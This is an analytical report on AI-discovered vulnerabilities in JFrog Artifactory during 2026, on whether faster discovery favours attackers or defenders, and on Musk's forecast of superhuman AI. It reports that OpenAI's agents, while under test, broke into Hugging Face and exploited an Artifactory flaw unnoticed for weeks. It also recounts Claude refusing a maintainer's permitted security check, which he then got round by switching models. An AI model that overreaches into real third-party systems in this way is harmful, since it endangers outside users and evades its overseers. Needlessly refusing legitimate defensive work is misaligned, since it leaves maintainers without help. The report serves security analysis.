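| CVE-2026-66384 | 12 August | 5.3, medium | Kostya Kortchinsky, OpenAI | OpenAI's agents found and used it, according to The Stack |
| CVE-2026-69105 | 12 August | High | Kostya Kortchinsky, OpenAI | Unclear |
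| CVE-2026-82329 | 28 August | 9.8, critical | No one | None |

JFrog and OpenAI both say OpenAI's models found the July zero-days, but neither has published a list that matches models to CVE numbers, so the table uses "probably". The records for CVE-2026-66014 and CVE-2026-65921 name employees and list the source of the discovery as unknown.

A person's name in a CVE record therefore does not rule out an AI discovery. OpenAI's policy is to credit flaws it finds in other companies' software to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark". OpenAI gave the name Aardvark to an AI agent that looks for flaws in code, but the policy also covers flaws that people find through ordinary research and audits. So even a credit in that form would not show how much of the work an agent had done.

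### What OpenAI's models found

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory during the test. It reported that flaw to JFrog, along with other Artifactory flaws that its models found in the review that followed.

Reports differ on how many flaws AI agents found. JFrog's account of its work with OpenAI doesn't give a number. The OECD's summary gives the number as nine, which matches the number of flaws JFrog fixed together in Artifactory 7.161.15. BleepingComputer credited eight of those to OpenAI and left out CVE-2026-65922. Adding CVE-2026-65618, whose record names an OpenAI researcher, to those eight would also make nine. JFrog had already fixed that flaw in an older version, 7.133.6, so it may have been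 found in earlier work.

Eight is the safest figure for the July release. Adding CVE-2026-65618 and Kortchinsky's two August flaws gives the total of at least eleven.

JFrog rated five of the nine flaws fixed in 7.161.15 as high severity and four as medium. Some could let a user with limited rights temporarily become an administrator, write files in the wrong place or read secrets used to build software. According to JFrog's release notes, as summarised by ToolsLib, an attacker could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack if the owner had turned on anonymous access. Anonymous access is off by default.

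CVE-2026-66014 is the closest of these to CVE-2026-82329, the flaw Rauch wrote about. JFrog classified both as improper authentication. Their severity scores, 8.8 and 9.8, differ only because an attacker needed an account with few rights to use CVE-2026-66014 and no account to use CVE-2026-82329. That difference matters a lot for a server that strangers can reach, but the two flaws may have been about equally hard for an agent to find by searching the code. JFrog's short descriptions don't give enough detail to tell.

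Some of the evidence for the models' role comes from their own reasoning, which OpenAI researchers showed at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a slide showing an agent's reaction to finding a flaw that gave it administrator rights: "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" The agent had previously assumed it lacked that access. This record is better evidence than a credit because it shows the agent making the discovery.

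According to the talk, the agents also worked unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI began testing one of the models, a research prototype, on 7 May, and the model first exploited an Artifactory flaw on 26 May. OpenAI investigated only in early July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. It had patched the flaw they were using by 6 July, about six weeks after the first exploit. JFrog's figure of less than two days from "the first security event" to a fully patched system seems to count from the outage.

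### NetSPI's findings and the Codex finding

In April 2026, before OpenAI's test began, NetSPI reported four bugs to JFrog, which later published them under two CVE numbers. Together the bugs let a stranger copy any file from an Artifactory server, which could expose a company's unreleased software and any passwords its programmers had left in it. NetSPI did not demonstrate full control of the server, but attackers later gained it by combining one of the flaws NetSPI had found, CVE-2026-42018, with CVE-2026-42016.

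The Codex finding went further than NetSPI's. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026) describes research from the cybersecurity blog Edra but does not name the researcher, who gave Codex Artifactory's code. Four hours later, Codex returned a complete attack chain, a series of flaws that an attacker can use one after another. The chain let someone with no account run their own programs on the server, which is at least as serious as what JFrog described for CVE-2026-82329.

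Others may have found at least one flaw in the chain before Codex did. The first step, as PentesterLab describes it, closely resembles the authentication bypass that NetSPI reported in April. JFrog published its notice on that flaw five days before PentesterLab's newsletter. PentesterLab doesn't say when Codex was run or which version of Artifactory it examined.

Finding the same flaw as NetSPI would be good evidence of Codex's ability if Codex worked before 12 August and did not know of NetSPI's research. The evidence would be weaker if Codex worked later and could read JFrog's notice, which made part of the answer public. Either way, Codex had to combine several flaws into a working attack, which is often harder than finding one of them.

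The case also rests on one secondhand account, a newsletter item of a few sentences that omits much of what a reader would need to judge the work.

### What people contributed

"An AI found it" can mean that people did much of the work or very little. The table shows people's role in each case, according to public accounts.

| Case | Who chose Artifactory | What the AI had to work with | Who directed the search | How anyone checked the result |
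|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | No one, since Artifactory was part of the test system | A running server and no source code | Staff set hacking tasks, and the models chose how to pursue them | The flaw worked on the running server |
| OpenAI's review after the test | OpenAI's staff | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but OpenAI reported the flaws and JFrog fixed them |
| NetSPI's research | NetSPI's researchers | Decompiled code | The researchers, who used Claude for analysis | The researchers copied a file from a test server |
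| The Codex finding | The researcher | Decompiled code | The researcher started the search with a borrowed prompt | Not stated |

The flaw the models exploited during OpenAI's test is the best example of an agent finding a flaw by itself. The models came across Artifactory while trying to complete other tasks, and nobody had told them to attack it. They learned the flaw was real when their exploit worked.

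OpenAI's staff still shaped the search by giving the models tasks that called for hacking, switching off safeguards that normally stop such work, and supplying an enormous amount of computing time. An equally capable model doing someone's bookkeeping would have had much less reason to look for a flaw in Artifactory.

OpenAI wrote that the incident showed models could find new attack paths in real systems without the source code. That statement covers the whole incident, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and does not rule out that the models examined Artifactory's compiled program.

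NetSPI's case is closer to ordinary research with a faster tool. JFrog distributes much of Artifactory as compiled Java, which a decompiler can turn back into readable code, although some details differ from the original. NetSPI's researchers used Claude to map this code, trace calls between its parts and search for particular functions. They wrote that AI made the work significantly faster, but did not say how long it took or would have taken without Claude.

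In the Codex case, the researcher chose the target and supplied decompiled code, then apparently left the search to the agent. Supplying the code saved time but probably took little skill, because NetSPI tested a free edition of Artifactory that anyone can download, and decompilers are mostly automatic. An agent with a terminal could probably have obtained and decompiled the code itself.

The choice of target may have helped more, since an agent asked to examine one product doesn't have to search thousands of others. By August, the researcher may also have known from JFrog's July notices that Artifactory had many flaws. But someone who wants to attack software companies already has good reasons to look at Artifactory, so having to name a target would not hold an attacker back for long.

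It is harder to judge how much the prompt mattered. The researcher reused one that another researcher, Adam Kues, had used to find a flaw in WordPress, so Kues's knowledge of how to set up such a search may have contributed to the Artifactory result. But a prompt, unlike a human expert, is easy to copy. If the same instructions work on products as different as WordPress and Artifactory, people with less experience can benefit from them.

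The biggest gap in the public account of the Codex case is how the result was checked. AI models sometimes report flaws that do not exist, and someone has to separate these from the real ones. PentesterLab does not say whether Codex, or later the researcher, tested the chain on a running server, or how many false leads came first. If the researcher spent days confirming the result, the four-hour figure leaves out most of the work.

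Rauch wrote that agents can find such flaws, and his claim covers cases where a person points an agent at a product and leaves it to search. OpenAI's test and the Codex case both fit that description. In NetSPI's case, people led the search and Claude assisted them, so it does not fit.

### Three million GPU hours and four hours

JFrog's figure of 3 million GPU hours and PentesterLab's figure of four hours can't be directly compared to judge how hard Artifactory was to break. GPU hours measure computing effort, while the four hours in the Codex case are elapsed time, during which Codex may have used one chip or many.

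The Codex run must still have used far less computing, though the exact amount is not public. To use 3 million GPU hours in four hours, Codex would have needed 750,000 GPUs. Even 100 GPUs running the whole time, which would be a lot for a single researcher, would have used 400 GPU hours, or one 7,500th of OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI's 3 million hours also covered much more than the search for Artifactory flaws. Many agents were working on many tasks, and Axios reports that OpenAI resumed training after it thought it had dealt with the outage. The total may therefore include computing that OpenAI would have done anyway.

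Elapsed time gives a somewhat fairer comparison. OpenAI's research model first exploited an Artifactory flaw 19 days after testing began, while Codex produced its chain in four hours. But the research model was working on a different task and nobody had told it that Artifactory was worth examining, whereas Codex started with a target, the code and a prompt that had already worked.

The gap suggests that a narrow search can take much less work than an open-ended one. It does not show that AI became thousands of times better at finding flaws between July and August, or that four hours is typical. OpenAI's figure includes a great deal of failed and irrelevant work, while the Codex figure comes from a single success that someone thought worth publishing.

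A useful comparison would count all the computing and human time from the start of a search to a confirmed flaw, including failed searches. No one has published those totals for either case, so neither 3 million GPU hours nor four hours is a good estimate of the computing or time an attacker could expect to need.

### Mistakes in the press accounts

Several reports mix up these flaws, sometimes in ways that make the evidence for Rauch's claim look stronger or weaker than it is.

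The Stack describes CVE-2026-66384 as a critical flaw that OpenAI's agents used during their test. JFrog rated it medium, at 5.3, and an attacker needs an account to exploit it. The rating and the report that the agents used the flaw could both be right, because a CVSS score describes a flaw in general, and one with a modest score can be very useful in a particular network. But readers who take "critical" as a severity rating will think OpenAI's models found a flaw with the same rating as CVE-2026-82329. None of the flaws credited to OpenAI is rated critical on JFrog's list.

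The timing made the two flaws easy to confuse. On 27 August, CISA added CVE-2026-66384 to its list of flaws used in attacks (AI Analytics, *CVE-2026-66384*, 2026). JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-82329 the next day.

It is also unclear which flaws OpenAI's models exploited. OpenAI's statement mentions exploiting one Artifactory flaw during the test and finding others in the review. BleepingComputer used "zero-days" in its headline, which might suggest that the models used all eight flaws credited to OpenAI in July. JFrog wrote of "chained vulnerabilities" but, according to ToolsLib, did not say which. The flaw that The Stack names was not in the July group, since JFrog published it on 12 August.

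OECD's AI-generated summary of 31 August makes a different mistake by classifying the discovery of the nine zero-days as a possible danger, on the grounds that no harm had yet occurred. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed more than a month earlier. The summary therefore understates the July case, in which the models used a flaw against a real system. That is stronger proof of ability than an untested report.

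Reports that treat all the Artifactory flaws as one story give the newer flaw an AI origin that no one has documented.

### How far the evidence supports Rauch

No public evidence supports the strongest reading of Rauch's post, that an agent found CVE-2026-82329. JFrog said in July that it credits the researchers who found the flaws it works with OpenAI to fix, and it repeatedly named OpenAI employees that summer. It would probably have done so again if OpenAI's models had found this flaw, so the lack of such a credit is modest evidence that they didn't.

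People could also have found the flaw without an agent. In May 2024, before AI agents were much good at such work, JFrog disclosed CVE-2024-4142, a critical Artifactory flaw that could let a user with few rights gain administrator access. JFrog credited Matthias Kaiser of Apple, who also found two of the flaws it had published that March.

Rauch's words best fit the reading that an agent could have found CVE-2026-82329, and the evidence for that reading is much better. By the time he posted, OpenAI's models had very likely found CVE-2026-66014, a flaw of the same general type. Its rating differed only because it required an account. Codex had also produced a chain that required no account and gave at least as much control. The Codex case is less well documented, but the two cases support each other because different people set up the searches in different ways.

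CVE-2026-82329 was almost certainly present in the copies of Artifactory that OpenAI's models, Codex and NetSPI's researchers examined, because MITRE's record counts every version before the August fixes as affected. There is no public sign that any of them found it, which counts against this reading. OpenAI's models had months and a vast amount of computing time, and they later took part in a review that found further flaws.

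The agents may have missed this flaw because they were looking for something else. An agent that has found one way in may have no reason to look for another, and Codex had done what the researcher asked once it had a complete chain. Or one of these searches may have found the flaw and JFrog left out the credit. It is reasonable to conclude that an agent could have found the flaw, but the apparent misses make it hard to argue that any good agent would have found it quickly.

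The third reading, that agents regularly find flaws of this kind, depends on how narrowly one defines "this kind". OpenAI was credited with finding at least eleven flaws in Artifactory in a single summer, which is a lot, and several were serious. But they came from one company, probably in large part from one series of tests, so they are not eleven independent successes. None of them alone scored as high as CVE-2026-82329. The Codex chain is the only known case in Artifactory where an agent's work gave a stranger comparable control.

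Artifactory may also have been an unusually easy product to find flaws in that summer. Only one flaw had been published in almost two years, so it may have accumulated mistakes that any thorough search, by people or by AI, would have found. Agents might find far fewer flaws in a product that researchers had examined constantly. The Artifactory cases show that agents can find serious flaws in an important product, and more than one group had used agents to do so by August. But there are too few cases to reliably estimate how often agents find flaws that let a stranger take over a server under default settings.

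## Whether faster discovery helps attackers or defenders

If Rauch is right and AI agents can find flaws like the one in Artifactory, both software makers and criminals can use them to search the same products. Some security specialists expect makers to gain more, because they can repair old flaws before attackers find them. Others worry more about attackers, who may need only a hint to work out an attack while customers take weeks to install the fix.

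### Repairing old flaws first

In its July account of the zero-days that OpenAI's models had found, JFrog argued that if a model can find a way into a system that no person had noticed, defenders can use the same ability to find and close such openings first. JFrog said this depends on vendors reacting immediately, and called a zero-day that a vendor leaves unpatched for weeks "a gift to attackers".

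JFrog concluded that customers should judge a supplier by how quickly it repairs flaws. A short list of known flaws is no longer much reason for trust. Artifactory's list was very short before July 2026, although many of the flaws published that summer had probably existed long before then.

The argument that faster discovery helps defenders rests on these flaws having existed before AI found them. Customers were running servers with CVE-2026-82329 before 28 August, and anyone who had discovered it privately could have broken in without warning. An update removes the flaw from every server that installs it. If a product contains a limited number of serious flaws, a vendor that keeps searching should eventually find fewer. But programmers keep adding code, so vendors also have to search each new version.

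Software makers have some advantages in this search. They have the source code, know how the parts should fit together, and can examine a version before anyone else sees it. AI companies can also give them a head start, as Anthropic did when it gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model. According to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, governments and banks wanted access to patch their software before adversaries found the same bugs. Mozilla, Cloudflare and other early users praised the model. But the bulletin also described open-source maintainers, many of them short of money, growing angry at the number of reports they received.

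JFrog's record that summer was mixed. It fixed CVE-2026-82329 on every supported branch in one day, but it fixed CVE-2026-42018 on one branch 106 days later than on another.

### Attackers who need only a hint

Someone who finds a software flaw usually agrees with the software's maker to keep it secret until a fix is ready, an arrangement called an embargo. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) argued that embargoes no longer give maintainers much time. He is the OCaml maintainer whose web server received probes about ten minutes after he shared a patch. His essay appeared on 22 August, six days before JFrog disclosed its flaw, and programmers were still discussing it in October, when InfoQ covered it in *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

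An embargo protects users only if attackers can do little without the details. Madhavapeddy argued that an agent needs only a general direction and can do the rest of the research itself. Before sharing his patch, he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to check the affected code for a particular kind of weakness. It refused because he lacked the special access that Anthropic requires for such work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, ran the check and found several related flaws. His agent also produced a working attack on a test server in under a minute. Claude's safeguard hindered the person fixing the flaw, and an attacker could have avoided it by switching models, as Madhavapeddy did.

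His test gave the agent the affected code and the type of weakness, which is more than a rumour would provide. The code was also a single library, much smaller than Artifactory. Willison had already passed the argument on, and Schneier (2026) did the same on his security blog in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, but neither added a second case.

Madhavapeddy also cited a 2024 experiment in which Fang and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public description and one (7%) when it did not. Models have improved greatly since then, so the percentages are out of date, but they show how much a short description can help.

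He also cited Google's figures for the mean time to exploit, the average gap between the release of a fix and the first attack. The average was about 63 days in 2018 and 2019, fell below zero in 2024, and is now minus seven days, so the first attack comes on average a week before the fix. This is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because a negative average has to include zero-days that attackers were using before a fix existed, and a few that they used for months can lower it a lot. The average therefore doesn't show how quickly attackers learn from a patch. Most of the fall also came by 2024, before agents were much good at such work.

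Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after its public disclosure, although no exploit had been published. For a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the first attempt came after 20 hours. These times don't show whether the attackers used AI.

Madhavapeddy thinks the main constraint is now repair. Flaws have become easy to find, but maintainers can't check reports and release fixes any faster than before, and a fix that breaks nothing else takes more work than an attack. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, took a more even view in June in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. Valsorda argued that attackers and maintainers can run the same models and then both have to work out which reported flaws are real. That job is probably harder for maintainers, because they have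 to deal with all the flaws, while an attacker needs only one that works.

JFrog, Madhavapeddy and Valsorda all want faster repair, but they are not equally able to provide it. JFrog has paid staff and a cloud service it can update itself. Google can send small fixes directly to Chrome users, as Madhavapeddy noted, but OCaml's maintainers do not control the machines that run their software.

Rauch's claim also affects how useful an embargo is. If agents still need a hint to find such flaws, secrecy protects customers until the fix comes out, and the public notice then helps attackers. If agents can find them unaided, a vendor gains little from secrecy and should publish its fix as soon as it is ready.

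### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested these arguments on a much larger scale. Security researchers found them in AI-assisted audits. The flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. The PHP team planned to release fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but news of the flaws got out first. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

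At least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws during the embargo. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a statement from Amazon, which had found an attempt to exploit them on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the fix. Amazon saw more attempts in the last twelve hours before the release, apparently from several groups. It did not know whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real system, or how the first attacker had learned of the flaws. That attacker may have received a leak, found them independently, or given an agent a rumour to work from.

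The mass break-ins many people feared had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. The confirmed successes were on decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, who had deliberately made them easier to attack.

Jake Knott, head of threat intelligence at watchTowr, told SC Media UK that the whole industry had spent almost a week "throwing their token budgets" at the flaws, that is, paying to run AI models on them. Asked whether reliable attacks on all kinds of servers were under way, he answered with "a firm 'No'". This counts against the strongest version of Madhavapeddy's argument, because attackers had the patches, detailed public discussion and capable AI models but still no known attack that worked everywhere. The security company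 Trail of Bits said it had built an attack that worked on ordinary production servers, but did not release it.

Three days later, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, described 24 compromised firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network), two of which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Most of these attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, so real break-ins had already happened when the public evidence was still limited to decoys.

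Dream's report is the best evidence from the PHP case that faster discovery helps attackers. The attacker had adapted the attack to one type of firewall within about three days of the fix. Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used two Chinese AI services, DeepSeek and Kimi. Greig's article does not describe what the AI tools did, and they may have written the attack or only helped with routine programming. CISA declined to comment on the report.

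The PHP flaws were hard to exploit widely because the attack depended on each server's setup and load. But attackers could exploit CVE-2026-82329 under Artifactory's default settings, and CISA judged that they could automate the attack. The limited damage in October is therefore poor evidence that defenders would do as well against a flaw like Artifactory's.

Irei asked whether the response to the PHP flaws was justified or "mass hysteria". It's impossible to tell from the small number of known victims, since some sites may have escaped because they closed or updated quickly. Large hosting companies could do this for many customers at once, and DreamHost had installed the fixes across its whole network by about 22 October.

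### What would settle the dispute

Three kinds of evidence would show who gains more from AI agents: how soon attacks follow a fix, how soon customers install it, and whether the attackers used AI. The table compares the two cases.

| Evidence | Artifactory, CVE-2026-82329 | PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Fix released | 28 August | 21 October |
| First known attempt | 29 or 30 August | 17 October, before the fix |
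| First known break-in on a real system | 31 August | About 23 October |
| Installation of the fix | 49% of servers scanned by Wiz were still exploitable after two weeks | No comparable figure |
| Evidence that attackers used AI | None | Dream found AI tools in one campaign |

In both cases the first known break-ins came two or three days after the fix. That is fast, but skilled people can also work out an attack in three days without agents. To show that agents had made attackers faster, researchers would need to compare many flaws of similar difficulty from before and after agents became good at this work, excluding flaws that attackers knew about before the fix.

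The order of events at Artifactory suggests that publication helped the attackers. No reported attack through CVE-2026-82329 predates JFrog's notice, and within five days of it there were hundreds of thousands of attempts. If attackers' agents had been finding such flaws easily without help, some might have used this one earlier. Attacks can go unnoticed, though, so the lack of reports is not conclusive.

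How quickly customers install a fix may matter more than how quickly attackers move. Suppose attackers need three days to work out an attack. A customer who updates on the second day is safe, and one who updates after two weeks is exposed for 11 days. If an agent cuts the three days to one hour, the slow customer is exposed for almost 14 days and the quick customer for almost two. Faster attacks would therefore make the most difference to customers who update quickly, because slow ones are already exposed for most of the time before they update.

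A software vendor can release a fix within hours and still leave self-hosted customers exposed for weeks, which weakens JFrog's argument. JFrog acknowledged that these customers need more time and coordination to update. CISA's deadline for federal agencies, 5 September, was five days after the first known break-in. If attackers keep getting faster, vendors may have to install more updates automatically, and customers may have to keep servers like Artifactory off the public internet.

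The balance could shift towards defenders over time. If AI helps software makers remove most of the old flaws, later searches should find fewer serious ones, even in products that researchers keep examining closely. A fall in new security notices would not prove this, since people may have stopped looking. A burst of discoveries like Artifactory's in the summer of 2026 is consistent with faster discovery helping either side, because it revealed many flaws to fix but also gave customers a lot of work to keep up.

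### Whether attackers used AI against Artifactory

No public evidence shows that criminals or spies used AI to attack Artifactory. The only documented case of AI models exploiting the product is OpenAI's test. The Hacker News and Smith described Wiz's findings on the August and September attacks without mentioning AI use by the attackers.

The speed and scale of the attacks do not prove that the attackers used AI. Once someone has worked out the steps, an ordinary script can create an administrator account within minutes or try thousands of sites. Smith inferred from the number of independent groups that details of a working attack had spread quickly. Whoever broke into OpenInfra Europe's server before the exploit was public may have used an agent to work out the attack, but a capable person could have worked it out without one over the weekend.

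Attackers certainly used AI elsewhere that autumn. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) reported for Wiz on 23 November that successful attacks by AI agents had grown explosively in a few weeks. In one case Wiz had both the attacker's leaked logs and evidence from the victim's side, which is much stronger proof of AI use than speed alone.

Several of the attacks Wiz studied involved ARTEX, an AI hacking framework. Wiz had earlier reported that Storm-0940, a group it links to the Chinese state, tried to use ARTEX to break into software suppliers. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported that researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. About 90% first appeared after the framework disappeared from GitHub. The researchers counted by internet address, so they may have counted some panels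 twice, and a panel doesn't prove that its owner attacked anyone. A group that wants to reach software suppliers' customers would have good reason to target Artifactory, but neither report says that anyone used ARTEX against it.

The PHP case shows how easily people can link an AI-assisted attack to the wrong flaw. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reported that attackers had used the PHP flaws to steal login secrets from a European government body, with signs that they had used AI agents. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had linked the attack to the PHP flaws but withdrew that claim on 25 October because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. To show that attackers used an agent to exploit CVE-2026-82329, investigators would need evidence of both the AI use and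 how the attackers got in, such as an attacker's logs or an AI company's records that match the break-in on a particular server.

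## Musk's forecast of superhuman AI and the case against it

Elon Musk's forecast in the same thread covered everything people do on computers, while Rauch's claim was only about security flaws, so the Artifactory flaws alone cannot settle the forecast. The order of the posts also suggests that Musk was not drawing a conclusion about security.

### The exchange on X

Free Press Journal reported that Musk, in his first reply to Rauch, recalled a remark by Larry Page about AI's aptitude for hacking. Rauch answered that people were almost running out of things AI cannot do. Musk then posted his forecast at 1:54 a.m. UTC on 31 August.

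Rauch's answer and Musk's forecast apparently both came within about four minutes of Musk's post about Page. Free Press Journal embedded two of Musk's posts in its article, the forecast and another that is presumably the one about Page. The ID number of that other post dates it to about 1:50.

Rauch's answer had moved the conversation from one kind of flaw to AI's abilities in general, and Musk continued from there. He did not mention hacking, software or security, and he gave no argument for his forecast. Free Press Journal linked the forecast to Page's remark, which could leave readers thinking that Musk had inferred it from the Artifactory flaw. If JFrog announced that one of its engineers had found CVE-2026-82329 by hand, Rauch would lose his example, but Musk's forecast would be hardly less likely.

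Free Press Journal also reported that Musk had named nine fields: coding, research, writing, analysis, design, legal work, accounting, customer support and scientific modelling. It took the list from a summary circulating on X. In the forecast itself, Musk wrote "anything digital" and named no field or profession, so someone else may have added the examples, though they fairly illustrate what the forecast would include.

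### What Musk predicted

Musk wrote that by the end of 2027, 16 months later, AI would be capable of "anything digital" at a superhuman level. He excluded only work that involves "shaping atoms".

The forecast is about ability, so it could come true even if most companies still employed people to do the work because of cost, law, habit or distrust. It also covers *anything* digital, so it would be false if people remained better at even one important computer task.

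"Superhuman" is less clear, since it could mean better than a typical accountant or better than the best one. Musk probably meant better than the best, judging by his comparison the next day with a chess program that no grandmaster can beat. Free Press Journal wrote that AI would "match or exceed" human capability, which is a weaker claim because a system that only matches people is not superhuman.

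Musk's forecast excludes physical work, such as plumbing, surgery and manufacturing. Many jobs combine physical work with work done on a computer. A chemist can design an experiment on a computer, but someone has to mix the chemicals, and the results often determine what to design next. The forecast covers only the design, but an AI that cannot get experimental results may also design worse experiments.

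Musk repeated the forecast in two other forms within a month, both in a speech by video link on 1 September to a meeting of the G20 group of large economies in North Carolina. IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026) quotes him as predicting that sometime in 2027 AI would write software at "Stockfish-level", a reference to the chess program, meaning that no human could compete. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the speech, reports that he expected AI to do almost any task that does not involve moving atoms within 12 to 18 months. Eighteen months from the speech is around the start of March 2028, two months after the deadline he had posted the day before.

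According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作 人类将无法与AI竞争软件开发* (2026), Musk expected AI to complete all digital work independently by the end of 2027 and fully replace the people who do it. IANS's direct quotations do not include the claim about replacement, which is much stronger than the claim that AI will be able to do the work.

Later in September, Musk replied to a post by François Chollet, an AI researcher who had predicted in 2021 that most sciences would become branches of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* reports that Musk called this timeline "conservative" and wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or maybe 2028 at the latest. This deadline is up to a year later than the one in his 31 August forecast, but the new forecast has no exception for physical work.

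| When Musk spoke | What he expected of AI | Deadline | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Outperforms people at everything | 2030 to 2040 | 13 to 23 years |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | About 20 months |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | As early as the end of 2026 | About 11 months |
| 31 August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 16 months |
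| 1 September 2026 | Writes software better than anyone | During 2027 | Up to 16 months |
| September 2026 | Beats all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 15 to 27 months |

Mehta describes Musk's timeline as shrinking, while Musk's critics say he keeps pushing the date back. Each description fits part of the table. Between 2017 and 2024, Musk brought the date forward by at least four years. Since 2024 he has moved it later, and it has stayed about one to two years away.

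### The case for the forecast

AI improved a great deal even in the weeks after Musk posted. Ten weeks later, on 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of a new model that differ in their safeguards. In testing before release, the model had designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It had also helped Anthropic's engineers move software between systems when this would otherwise have been infeasible.

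The model also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Andrew Wiles's original proof is more than a hundred pages long and relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics.

The range of these results supports Musk's forecast more than any single result does. They include work in electronics, theoretical physics and pure mathematics, which are quite different subjects. A forecast about all digital work would look weak if AI were improving only at programming.

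If AI becomes better than people at writing software, it can also do more of the work of building its successors, which may improve at other digital work faster than today's models do. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It would explain why someone might expect superhuman programming during 2027 and superhuman ability at everything else soon afterwards, although Musk did not state that argument in his post.

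The exception for physical work also makes the forecast more plausible. At the G20 meeting, Musk gave robots a much longer timetable, predicting well over a billion humanoid robots in about ten years. Robots need factories and parts, whereas a developer can copy a new AI model to thousands of computers in a day.

Musk himself identified a serious obstacle, a shortage of electricity. He told the G20 that AI chips would be short of at least 15 gigawatts of power in 2027, because chip production was growing by 40 to 50% a year and the power supply outside China by only 10 to 20%. A shortage would mainly limit how many copies of a model can run, so it would affect how widely AI is used more than how capable it is. But training new models also takes power, so a shortage could delay their development.

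The chip figures also weaken an argument Musk made in 2024. He said the computing hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, and gave this as a main reason to expect AI to overtake people soon. At 40 to 50% a year, chip production takes about six or seven years to grow tenfold. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since each new generation of chips does more work than the last, but the growth he described in 2026 was still much slower. His argument would now have to rely more on better software and training methods.

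### What Musk stands to gain

Musk had just spent heavily to improve the Grok models, which his company xAI develops. On 15 August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays The Information's account of a meeting where Musk addressed Cursor's staff. According to five anonymous insiders, he told them that xAI had fallen behind and that the purchase was meant to help it catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

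Two weeks later, Musk told governments that people would soon be unable to compete with AI at writing software. He had just bought a coding tool, so the claim benefits him, though it benefits his competitors equally. The purchase also suggests that he believes the claim, at least about software.

The White House organised the G20 meeting, and Digital Journal's *Zuckerberg, Musk make plea at G20 for more AI data centers* (2026) describes the organisers as dedicated to keeping AI largely free of government rules. Musk also urged countries to build power plants and offer the electricity to AI companies, and to let new technologies go on sale without prior approval. Governments are more likely to act quickly if they think superhuman AI is little more than a year away.

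These interests are a reason to give little weight to Musk's word alone, but they are not evidence against his forecast, which depends on what AI can do.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, answered Musk on 2 September. He quoted a forecast by Musk as if it were new, then revealed that it dated from April 2024. Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". The end of 2025 passed without any such AI. Marcus accused Musk of quietly moving the date from 2025 to 2027, and compared this with a decade of overoptimistic predictions about driverless cars.

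Marcus had offered to bet Musk $1 million against the 2024 forecast. He wrote in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that moments later an investor, Damion Hankejh, had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus offered $1 million again in 2026. Musk did not respond to him either time.

The failed forecast is good evidence that Musk's dates are unreliable. It is weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do at the end of 2027, because someone who keeps predicting the same thing too early will eventually be right if it happens at all. "Smarter than any one human" is also so vague that people could argue about it for years, while the forecast about digital work at least points to tasks that someone could test. In 2024 Musk called his forecast a guess, but he attached no such warning to the post of 31 August.

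Musk's silence on Marcus's bets is weak evidence that he doubted his forecast. He may have ignored Marcus for other reasons, and $1 million is a trivial sum to him.

Marcus also listed things that capable people can do but machines still struggled with, starting with not making things up. Invented facts remain a problem, including in security research. But people also misremember and make mistakes, so a superhuman system would only have to do so less often than the best people in the field. Invention is a real obstacle in legal work, where a made-up precedent can ruin a case, but a small one in the search for software flaws, where an attempt to exploit a made-up flaw fails immediately.

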